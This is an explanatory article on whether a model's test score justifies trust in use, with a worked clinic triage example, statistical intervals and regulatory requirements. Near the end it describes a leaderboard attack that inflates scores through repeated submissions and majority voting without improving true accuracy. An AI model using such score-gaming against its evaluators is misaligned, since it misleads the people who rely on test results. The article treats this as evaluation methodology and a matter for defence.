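# When passing a test justifies trusting an AI model: matching test cases to the cases met in use

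## Trusting a model because it passed a test

Evaluators test an AI model by running it on cases with known correct answers, scoring its outputs and comparing the score with a pass mark. People deciding whether to use a model rely heavily on the results, because few of them can inspect how a modern model arrives at its outputs. But they care about how the model will behave on the cases that come up in use, and nobody has tested it on those. Whether a good score justifies trusting the model on these later cases is partly a statistical question and partly a question about what trust is.

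*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks, public tests that rank models against one another, to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had funded early AI research on the basis of grand promises and then struggled to judge whether any of it had made progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which gave researchers a concrete problem and public data for building models. DARPA then measured performance on data the researchers had not seen. Today's benchmarks follow the same plan. On MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits, current methods identify about 99.87% correctly. That figure measures accuracy on one fixed collection of images, so a bank that wants to read handwritten cheques needs further reason to expect the same accuracy on its cheques.

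A hypothetical clinic receives more written messages from patients, in English and Spanish, than its staff can read promptly. It buys a model that flags urgent messages so that a nurse sees them first. An urgent message that the model doesn't flag may wait for hours. The clinic will accept the model if it misses at most 2% of urgent messages overall and at most 5% of those in each language. Nobody at the clinic knows how the model processes a message, so the staff must rely on a test result.

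### What trust in a model consists of

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adapts a sociological definition of trust between people to AI models. Under that definition, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires risk, which the paper defines as an event that A considers undesirable and possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks a default if the score is wrong. If she knows this and uses the score anyway because she believes it will be right, she trusts the model. At the clinic, the nurse can trust the message sorter in this sense, but patients who have never heard of it cannot, even though they carry most of the risk.

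An experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task therefore measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed the datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models' outputs. They judged that in only two or three was the task laborious enough for a person, and a mistake harmful enough, for trust to be a meaningful question.

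Trusting a model also means trusting it to do something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, a stated behaviour that the user expects the model to maintain, and that the contract includes the context of use. A medical classifier may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features, so trust in one context does not carry over to the other. Even trust that a model is correct can be limited to certain cases. If a yes/no classifier is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, and its errors are random, the user has no reason to rely on any of its answers. But if the errors cluster in one group of loan applicants, a user who knows the pattern can rely on the model for everyone else, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

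Jacovi and colleagues then distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. Either can exist without the other. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They test for this by asking whether the user's trust would change if someone intervened to make the model worse at maintaining the contract.

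Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be right. But the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even when nothing goes wrong. Sociologists usually count trust between people as justified if the trusted person did not betray it. The causal definition is stricter. One way to apply it is to measure users' trust, make the model worse or better, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for doing this remain underdeveloped.

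Distrust can also be warranted and useful. A nurse who knows that the sorter is weak on Spanish messages can read those herself and leave the English ones to the model. Razin and Alexander (2024) take a similar position on military testing in *Developing AI Trust*. They argue that trust should match a system's trustworthiness rather than be maximised for its own sake, and they note that vendors have an interest in maximising it.

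### Trust in the evaluation scheme

A user's trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model reaches its outputs and that this process match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which amounts to a short list of yes/no questions, is easy to follow, but a layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning on the task looks like gains no intrinsic trust from following it. Extrinsic trust rests on the model's observed behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims with one who shows signs of competence, such as a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run the model and observe its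 behaviour is both. Whether or not that argument is right, the clinic has to base its trust on the model's observed behaviour.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", which consists of the test cases, how they were chosen, the scoring rule and the pass mark. Both the model and the scheme have to be trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues write that anyone who calls a scheme trustworthy has to give grounds for believing that the mix of test cases "matches the distribution of the true unseen instances" on which the user will need to trust the model, under a specific contract. They restate this as a guarantee that a model can pass only "if it is capable of maintaining the contract".

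A test can draw its cases from the same source as the cases met in use and still be so short or lenient that a poor model passes. The claim that the cases match and the claim that a poor model would fail therefore each need their own evidence. The second claim is closer to the idea of warranted trust, because a test result can tie a clinic's trust to the model's ability only if a less able model would probably have scored worse.

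A record of success at one task can also lead people to trust a system with another. Razin and Alexander describe the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system with an autonomous mode. In the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Testers had run a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. The war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features absent from those tests. Operators had time to halt both engagements and did not, which Razin and Alexander attribute partly to confidence built on the earlier successes. The Patriot's success against missiles was weak evidence that it would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

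Two of the three routes to extrinsic trust that Jacovi and colleagues list are expert opinion and data from after deployment. Expert opinion gives people who could not judge a model themselves a reason to trust it, but the expert does not usually bear the user's risk. Whether to believe the expert is also a question of trust between people, which their account of AI does not settle. Cases from real use are the most realistic evidence available, apart from changes over time. But nobody controls which cases arise, so rare situations may hardly appear, and many cases come without a verified correct answer.

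The remaining way to justify trust is with a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Researchers generally regard test sets as imperfect stand-ins for real use. Jacovi and colleagues accept this for the contract "good performance in general" but point out that evaluators can choose test cases to target a narrower contract. For example, to check that a model does not discriminate by race, an evaluator can assemble two large, convincing collections of cases from people of different races and compare the results.

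Two studies of systems similar to the clinic's show how unrealistic a test set can be. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians label 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Of these messages, 165 described a hazard. They also used 41 cases scripted by physicians, 27 of which described a hazard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the scripted hazards and 29.7% of the real ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% and 32.1%. Twenty-seven hazards is a small sample, but chance alone can't explain a drop this large. Colloquialisms appeared in 59% of the real messages and 20% of the scripted cases.

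A test set can also make a system look worse than it is in use. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a much simpler system that flagged possible mental health crises in chat messages to a telehealth provider. On a test set of 481 past messages, it correctly left only 12% of the non-crisis messages unflagged and raised false alarms on the rest. Over a month of real use, with 102,471 messages, it left 97% of them unflagged, while the share of crises it caught barely changed (99% in the test, 97.5% in use). The team attributed much of the gap to how it had collected the test cases. Real crises made up only about half a percent of the traffic, so to gather enough of them the team had included every message sent in the week before a recorded crisis. Non-crisis messages from those weeks are unusually hard to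 tell apart from crisis messages.

What has to hold, then, before test data or deployment data can support trust? Jacovi and colleagues name three assumptions:

- The data accurately represent the source they come from. The labels are correct, and the mix of cases is representative for the contract at the time of collection.
- Change in that source over time has a negligible effect.
- The metric represents the contract. A positive result implies that the model can maintain the contract, and a negative result implies that it cannot.

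They treat these assumptions as matters of degree, and the better the assumptions hold, the more valid the evaluation. At the clinic, the labels depend on someone's judgement of what counts as urgent, and the source changes when a flu season starts or a new group of patients signs up. The assumption about the metric is easy to underrate. Fairness has several formal measures, including demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) and equalised error rates. Each captures a different aspect of what people mean by fairness, and no model satisfies them all, so a model may pass on one measure and still break the contract as its users understood it.

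The matching requirement depends on representative data and a stable source. Only the assumption about the metric bears directly on whether an incapable model could pass, which also suggests that the two formulations require different things.

### Distributions, samples and error rates

A distribution here is a mix of cases, defined by which kinds occur and how often. The *test distribution* is the mix from which the evaluator drew the test cases. The *deployment distribution* is the mix the model meets in real use. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

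*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats the mix as a population of instances, each of which pairs an input with its correct answer. A random sample gives every member of the population the same chance of being drawn, as when each draw picks one voter uniformly at random from the entire electorate. The textbook warns that it is often hard to say what the population is, as with a random sample of spoken English sentences. The clinic has a milder form of this problem because its population consists of messages, not patients. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Massachusetts health system where patients who preferred Spanish made up 2.8% of primary care patients but only 1.1% of those who sent a message. If those patients wrote as often as other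 senders, a random thousand messages would include about eleven from them, so an evaluator there who wanted a hundred Spanish messages would have to search for them specifically.

Statisticians usually assume that test cases are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. "Independent" means that drawing one case does not change the chances of drawing any other, so twenty messages from one patient about one rash are not twenty independent cases. "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same mix. A separate condition is that the test set be *held out*, meaning that its cases played no part in building the model. If the vendor trained the sorter on the test messages, a good score may reflect little more than memorization.

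On such a test set the evaluator can compute the *observed error rate*, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the empirical error. For a model f and n test cases, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, it is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ scores the model's output against the correct answer. For the clinic, n counts urgent messages only, and ℓ is 1 if the model misses the message and 0 if it flags it, so R̂ is simply the share of urgent messages missed. The *expected error rate* is the average of the same score over the whole population:

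R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) is a new case drawn from the distribution the test data came from, and E is the average over all such cases. Nobody can observe R directly, but the contract is about R on the deployment distribution.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses exchangeability to explain why the observed rate is informative about the expected rate. If the model was chosen without using the sample, and new cases come from the same distribution, then any new message could have landed in the test set in place of one that did. Over many repeated samples, the observed rate therefore averages out to the expected rate. The argument fails if the clinic tries fifty models on the same thousand messages and keeps the one that scores best, because the choice of model then depends on the sample.

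In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) makes much the same distinction for language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without specifying which they mean. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator could have picked other questions. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly across the broader universe.

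The clinic tests the model on 1,000 urgent messages, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish. The model misses 9 of the English messages (1%) and 6 of the Spanish ones (6%), for an overall miss rate of 1.5%. The overall rate is under the clinic's 2% limit, but the Spanish rate is over its 5% limit, so the model would pass if the clinic checked only the overall rate. Both are observed rates, and a model with an expected miss rate of either 4% or 9% on Spanish messages could plausibly miss 6 out of 100.

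## Stating what the model must do, and on which cases

The clinic's contract limits the share of urgent messages that the sorter may miss, but it doesn't specify whose messages count. Parents write about their children, and some patients send a photo of a rash with little text. Suppose the vendor offers a test set of 1,000 urgent messages that adults sent through another hospital's web portal. Those messages may represent adult portal messages well but include nothing like a parent's message about a feverish baby. Until the clinic specifies which messages the sorter has to handle, nobody can tell whether the test set is representative. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a dataset's size and demographic balance cannot establish this on their own. Someone who knows the field has to justify the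 claim that the cases are representative.

### The parts of a contract

Jacovi and colleagues insist that a contract be explicit. Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Trust in AI*. A contract in his sense has three parts:

C = (D, {Tᵢ}, S)

D is a data distribution, the mix of cases on which the user wants to trust the model. Each task Tᵢ is a computable function that runs the model on some data and returns a measurement, such as the share of urgent messages missed. S is a success function that takes the model's results on the tasks and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

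For the clinic, D is the mix of urgent messages that its patients send in English and Spanish. The tasks measure the overall miss rate and the miss rate in each language. S returns 1 if all three rates are within the clinic's limits. A sorter that flagged every message would satisfy this contract because it would miss nothing, but it would save the nurses no time. A usable contract also needs a limit on false alarms, so D must include non-urgent messages.

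The success function can take either a sample or the whole distribution. On the clinic's sample S is 0, because the Spanish miss rate was over its limit. On the whole distribution S is unknown, and that is the value the clinic needs. Shen therefore defines a trustworthiness score for a model f:

Pr[S(f, {Tᵢ}, D) = 1 | B]

This is the probability that the model succeeds on the contract, given the evidence B about its behaviour. Shen means a subjective probability, so a vendor and a clinic that have seen different evidence can give the same model different scores.

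### Estimation and inference

How an evaluator gets such a score depends on whether the contract's own cases are available. If independent samples from D are plentiful and the tasks are clear, the evaluator can run the model on them and compute the score, which Shen calls *estimation*. The clinic could do this by having nurses label a random sample of recent messages. If it had only a few hundred messages, the vendor could train the sorter on messages from elsewhere and the clinic could save its own for the test, though the small sample would widen the margin of error.

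Testers have to rely on *inference* when samples from D don't exist yet or the contract is vague. A clinic opening its first Spanish-language service has no Spanish messages of its own to test on. It can test the sorter on translated English messages or on another clinic's Spanish messages, but then it has to argue that the result applies to its own patients. Using ten thousand translated messages instead of one thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't make the test messages any more like the clinic's real ones.

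Shen says researchers often tested early medical models on data from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another, when the evidence supported only a claim about the first. He advises evaluators to prefer estimation wherever they can. The boundary between his two terms is not sharp, though, because a clinic that samples last year's messages still has to infer that next year's will be similar.

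### Averages, groups, single cases and "never"

The success function also determines what kind of test the contract needs. For an urgent message x, let m(x) be 1 if the sorter misses x and 0 if it flags x.

The clinic's overall limit is a limit on an average:

E[m(X)] ≤ 0.02

A random sample of urgent messages is the right test for an average limit, but such a limit allows the errors to fall on a few people. If 1.1% of urgent messages were in Spanish (the share of senders who preferred Spanish in Rotenstein and colleagues' data), a sorter could miss all of them and still meet the 2% limit, as long as it missed no more than about 0.9% of the rest.

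A limit for every group rules this out:

E[m(X) | X in group g] ≤ 0.05, for each listed group g

The evaluator now has to sample each group separately and calculate the overall miss rate by weighting each group's rate by its true share. The clinic's 1.5% came from a test in which 10% of the messages were Spanish. If Spanish messages were 1.1% of urgent traffic, the same results would imply an overall rate of about 1.06%, and the Spanish rate would still be 6%.

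A limit on the average miss rate protects a small group only weakly. If a group sends a share p of the messages, its miss rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by p. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% for a group that sends a tenth of the messages, the overall limit would have to be 0.5%.

Someone also has to choose the groups. A sorter can meet the limit for Spanish messages but fail on those from older Spanish speakers. Shen points to a training method, distributionally robust optimisation, that reduces the worst average loss over subsets of the population, so it needs no list of groups. It can guarantee that the loss stays under a stated value on every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. The developer then has to choose the distance instead of the groups.

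With groups of one message each, the contract becomes a limit for every single case:

Pr[the sorter misses x] ≤ 0.05, for each urgent message x

This looks like a stricter group limit, but its meaning is unclear until the clinic says what the probability refers to. Shen treats every model as deterministic by counting its random seed, the number that sets its random choices, as part of the input. With the seed fixed, the sorter either flags a given message or misses it. If the 5% refers to the choice of seed, the evaluator can run each test message with a few hundred seeds and count the misses. That result covers the messages tested, and extending it to others requires an argument that the sorter treats similar messages alike.

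The clinic may instead mean that each patient should face at most a 5% risk. "The chest pain is back" may come from someone with heartburn or someone with heart disease, and no test set will contain enough patients with the same history and the same words to measure the risk for one of them. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about job applicants. An applicant can resemble the people in the data on every recorded feature but differ in unrecorded circumstances, and aggregate accuracy cannot show whether that has happened. In practice the clinic would have to limit the risk for groups of similar patients instead, or have a nurse who can see the record check the sorter's decisions.

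A "never" contract allows no failures at all on a stated set of cases:

m(x) = 0, for every x in the set

The clinic might require that the sorter flag every message in which a patient says they intend to kill themselves. A single miss shows that the sorter breaks this contract. A random sample with no misses only limits how common misses are likely to be. A better test is a deliberate search for failures, using misspellings, slang and sentences that switch between English and Spanish. Even if a long search finds nothing, the sorter may still miss a kind of message that the searchers did not think to try.

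The other way to support a "never" contract is to build the system so that the failure cannot occur. Shen's example is a model with a built-in physics engine, which guarantees that its decisions agree with the physics described there. It is extremely hard to trust an ordinary neural network to agree with known physics every time. The clinic could put a fixed rule in front of the sorter that sends any message containing a listed phrase straight to a nurse. Staff can check that rule completely, but it protects only patients who use a listed phrase, and someone who writes that her family would be better off without her may not. Shen notices the same trade-off when grading evidence about behaviour out of five. Some mathematical proofs score close to five for correctness but only one or two for relevance to the contract, while some results on held-out data score four for both.

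### Can every contract be written as a computation?

Shen's definition requires each task to be a computable function of the model's behaviour. He claims that all problems of trust between people and AI fit this form. He admits that ethical principles are hard to express this way, and that this difficulty has led some researchers, including Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, to favour interpretability. He answers that people should do the work of defining what they want. His point is a strong one for testing, because no test can show that a sorter breaks the contract "treat patients fairly" until someone says which result would count as unfair.

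Mukundan and colleagues do not mention Shen, but they give a reason to doubt that a computed score can always capture what a contract is about. Their example is an employer whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Let O stand for everything on record, with distribution p(o), and let Z stand for a hidden quality such as diligence. Any rule q(z | o) that links the two gives a joint distribution p(o)q(z | o), and adding up over z returns p(o) in every case:

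Σ p(o) q(z | o) = p(o), with the sum taken over all values of z

Infinitely many accounts of diligence therefore fit the records equally well. Choosing between them requires further assumptions or a different kind of evidence, not more records of the same kind or a better accuracy score.

The word "urgent" in the clinic's contract has this problem. It could mean that a nurse would label the message urgent, or that waiting would harm the patient. The clinic can compute a miss rate against the nurses' labels, but not easily against harm, because a nurse's prompt call may prevent the harm that would have shown the message to be urgent. If nurses underrate the urgency of Spanish messages, the sorter can match their labels perfectly and still leave Spanish-speaking patients waiting too long.

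Other targets are easier to define. Mukundan and colleagues accept that ophthalmologists' judgement is a valid standard for testing a model on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with visible signs in photographs of the retina. Shen concedes that interpretability helps when a contract is vague, since a person who understands a model may see that it is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. But he thinks people should write the contract first and then build a model that satisfies it. The critics show that a computable contract can measure the wrong thing, but they don't show how anyone could test a model without one.

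"Never" contracts have a different limit. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about its input-output behaviour. A cap on message length removes this obstacle in principle, because the evaluator could then try every message, but 26 letters and a space can fill 1,000 characters in about 10^1,431 ways, which is too many to test.

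This matters for a dispute about how much access an evaluator needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, the ability to run a model and see its outputs, and leaves open when they need more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such access is not enough. Running the sorter on a good sample is enough to estimate an average miss rate. The case for looking inside the model is strongest for "never" contracts, because an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

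### Models without a fixed use

All this assumes that the clinic can say what the model is for. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Suppose the clinic's staff also use a chatbot built on such a model to translate leaflets, summarise records and check doses, and will later use it for tasks nobody has thought of yet. The same article defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the clinic cannot test the chatbot's performance in this sense without a stated purpose.

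An evaluator could try to avoid this problem by defining a distribution over all possible inputs, which is mathematically easy. For example, giving every string of up to 1,000 characters the same probability is a complete definition, but almost every case it produces is gibberish. Mukundan and colleagues argue that being able to define a distribution does not mean the evidence supports it. What a person types next depends on what they want, on the interface and on the model's last reply, and an evaluator cannot infer the process that will produce the rest of a conversation from its earlier part. They conclude that benchmark averages cannot serve as guarantees unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test to future conversations.

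A developer may have logs of millions of real conversations. These are far better test cases than arbitrary strings, but they record what people asked an earlier model through an earlier interface, and people will ask different questions in response to a new model's replies.

Bean and colleagues (2026), cited by Mukundan and colleagues, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some participants left out information, and some didn't follow the model's recommendations consistently. A test that gives the model a complete description of each case therefore leaves out part of what happens in use. For a chatbot used this way, each case in the contract has to be a whole conversation with a user.

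The best reply to the argument is to make narrower claims about the model. Mukundan and colleagues themselves accept that evaluators may be able to defend a distribution of cases for a bounded workflow. They want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. The clinic could not reasonably claim that its chatbot is reliable in general, but it could claim that a named version translates the clinic's leaflets into Spanish with at most a stated rate of serious errors, and test that claim on a sample of leaflets. Where even a claim this narrow can't be tested, evaluators can test chosen scenarios and make claims about those alone.

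The reply works only if people stay inside the boundary. A limit that appears only in technical documentation may have little effect on what users do, so Mukundan and colleagues want it built into interfaces and staff procedures. For example, users are much more likely to stay within a translation tool's contract if the tool accepts only files from the leaflet folder than if it is an open chat window with a warning above it.

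### Rules that make someone name the cases

Regulators generally restrict the claim by requiring the company that sells a system to state what it is for. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material all count. A vendor that advertises its sorter for "all patient messages" would therefore find it hard to defend a test on only adult portal messages, even if the manual describes a narrower use.

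For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use, as far as the purpose requires. Article 42 presumes that a system meets this last requirement if its training and test data reflect that setting, which nearly restates the requirement.

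None of this specifies how representative the data must be. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "sufficiently representative datasets" among the terms that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. Article 9 requires providers to test against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the purpose, but it gives no numbers. In Shen's terms, the Act requires the provider to write down D, S and the tasks before the test, but lets the provider decide most of their content.

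That gives providers a reason to describe the purpose narrowly, since a narrow mix of cases is easier to represent. Article 9 limits the advantage by requiring them to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well. General-purpose systems fit the scheme badly. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that intended purpose comes from product safety law, and that a chatbot that can do all kinds of tasks has no specific purpose.

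The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices.

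The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks who the intended patients are. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended-use population. The agency published its recommendations in a non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which MedTech Dive reports the agency plans to finalize. If the sorter's maker names adults in primary care as the intended population, a clinic that uses the sorter on messages about children is relying on it for patients the maker's claim does not cover.

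Automated driving has the most developed version of the idea. The standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines a driving system's *operational design domain* as the conditions under which it is designed to work. These can include geography, weather, time of day and types of road and traffic. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at moderate speeds and without heavy snow. At the standard's Level 4, the system drives without human supervision inside its domain. If it is about to leave the domain, it must bring the car to a safe state without relying on a person to take over.

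The clinic can limit the sorter in the same way, to messages from adults in English and Spanish, and send everything else directly to a nurse. The system then has to identify which messages are outside the sorter's domain, and the clinic has to test that too. If the system misidentifies a Portuguese message as Spanish, the message will go to the sorter, which nobody has tested on Portuguese.

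## What a matched and independent sample proves

Suppose the clinic draws its test from the messages it receives. Nurses label randomly chosen messages from the past year until they have found 1,000 urgent ones from adults, none of which the vendor has seen. These are the 1,000 messages described earlier, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish, and the sorter missed 15 of the 1,000.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify a conclusion about unseen cases from the same source:

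- The test cases are independent of the model. For example, the developer did not train the model on them.
- The cases are independent draws from one distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).
- There are enough cases for the observed error rate to approximate the expected error rate.

If all three conditions hold, the observed error rate is probably close to the expected one. Wider conclusions, such as that the model is good at triage in general, require further conditions.

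To apply the result to next month's patients, the clinic must also assume that their messages come from the same distribution as the test cases. The sample is matched if this assumption is true.

Freiesleben and Zezulka regard their conditions as sufficient but not strictly necessary. The i.i.d. assumption, for instance, can be weakened to the assumption that the cases are a random sample from an existing population. The clinic's sample meets this weaker assumption even if the messages did not arise independently, as in a flu outbreak. But a conclusion that relies on it covers only last year's messages.

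### How far chance can move a score

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For one model and n test cases, each scored between 0 and 1, it is

Pr[ |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the observed rate differs from the expected rate by more than a margin ε. For 95% confidence, the clinic sets the right side to 0.05 and solves for the margin:

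ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) = √( 3.689 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.043

The expected miss rate is therefore within about 4.3 percentage points of the observed 1.5%, so it could be as high as 5.8%. This margin is far too wide to check whether the rate meets a 2% limit.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it holds for any distribution of scores, including the one with the most chance variation, where the model misses half the messages. Misses are much rarer here, so their count varies less. The number of misses in an i.i.d. sample follows the binomial distribution, so the clinic can use that instead. The upper end of the *exact binomial interval* is the miss rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain 15 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would contain 15 or more only 2.5% of the time.

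| Urgent messages | Missed | Observed rate | Hoeffding interval | Exact interval | Clinic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 0–5.8% | 0.8–2.5% | 2% |
| 900 English | 9 | 1% | 0–5.5% | 0.5–1.9% | 5% |
| 100 Spanish | 6 | 6% | 0–19.6% | 2.2–12.6% | 5% |

The overall limit of 2% lies inside the exact interval, so the test does not establish that the sorter meets it. A sorter that missed exactly 2% of urgent messages would miss 15 or fewer on about 15% of such tests. The upper end of the interval would fall below 2% only if the sorter missed no more than 11 of the 1,000. If it kept missing 1.5%, the clinic would need about 3,000 urgent messages to bring the upper end below 2%.

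The Spanish result is even less conclusive, since it doesn't show whether the sorter keeps or breaks the 5% limit. With only 100 Spanish messages, even a single miss would put the upper end of the interval at 5.4%. The English limit is the only one of the three that the test shows the sorter keeps.

The 95% means that if many clinics drew random samples and calculated exact intervals from them, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the expected rate. The 95% is not the probability that this sorter keeps its contract, which Shen's trustworthiness score requires. To calculate that probability, the clinic would also need a view, formed before the test, of how good such sorters tend to be. Because the clinic is checking three limits, each with up to a 5% chance that the interval misses the expected rate, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 15%.

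These intervals all describe averages, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular patient. They also provide little information about small groups. If eight of the Spanish messages came from people over 75 and the sorter missed one, the exact interval for that group would run from 0.3% to 53%. A larger sample narrows the interval for a group, but the result may no longer hold if the population changes, for example through a merger with another practice in January.

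### Why the test data can't show that they are i.i.d.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable" and treat it as a guide to collecting data. A good collection procedure and a bad one can produce files that look equally random. Suppose the clinic's export software had dropped every message with a photo. The nurses would then have drawn a random sample of messages without photos. No calculation on those messages could reveal the gap, so someone would have to know that patients send photos to notice it.

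Dependence between cases can be just as hard to see. Suppose the 1,000 messages came from 250 patients who sent four each, and the export removed the patients' identities. If the sorter's errors on messages from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

The test then contains about as much information as 400 independent messages, and the exact interval around 1.5% widens to roughly 0.6–3.2%.

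Data can sometimes refute the assumption. Duplicate messages are a warning sign, and so is a miss rate that climbs steadily through the year. But passing such checks doesn't confirm the assumption. The best evidence is a record of how the clinic collected the cases, including the complete list of messages, the random draw and any exclusions. Where the nurses looked also matters, because if they had searched only the messages flagged by an old keyword filter, they would have collected the urgent messages that are easiest to recognise.

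### Reusing a test

The independence condition fails when someone chooses the model by looking at its test score. A sorter with an expected miss rate of 2.5% has about a 2% chance of missing 15 or fewer out of 1,000. If the clinic tried fifty such sorters and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one did this well would be about two in three. The clinic would then buy a sorter that breaks its contract, even though the test result appears to support the choice.

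Statisticians can correct for this if the fifty sorters were fixed before anyone looked at the test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the corresponding version of Hoeffding's inequality, in which the right side is multiplied by the number of models k:

Pr[ some model's observed rate is off by more than ε ] ≤ 2k · exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 messages, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.2 for fifty and 7.3 for a thousand. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of models.

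The correction fails if earlier scores influenced the choice of later models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls such choices *adaptive* and points out that they are routine. A developer tests a model, changes a setting and tests it again, and each score gives the developer a little information about the particular test cases.

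Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises an entrant's score on a competition leaderboard without improving accuracy on new questions. The organiser keeps the answers to a set of yes/no questions secret but tells each entrant their score. An entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list happens to agree with the secret answers slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, a thousand random lists for 4,000 questions produce a final entry that scores about 61%, although it is right only half the time on new questions. The gap between the score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so four times as many submissions double it.

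Organisers can limit how much each score reveals about the test set. Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, in which the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test cases, the error then grows no faster than about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses submissions. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which checks whether a model does about as well on the test set as on its training data. The developer learns only that the two results are close or, if they aren't, gets the test score with random noise added.

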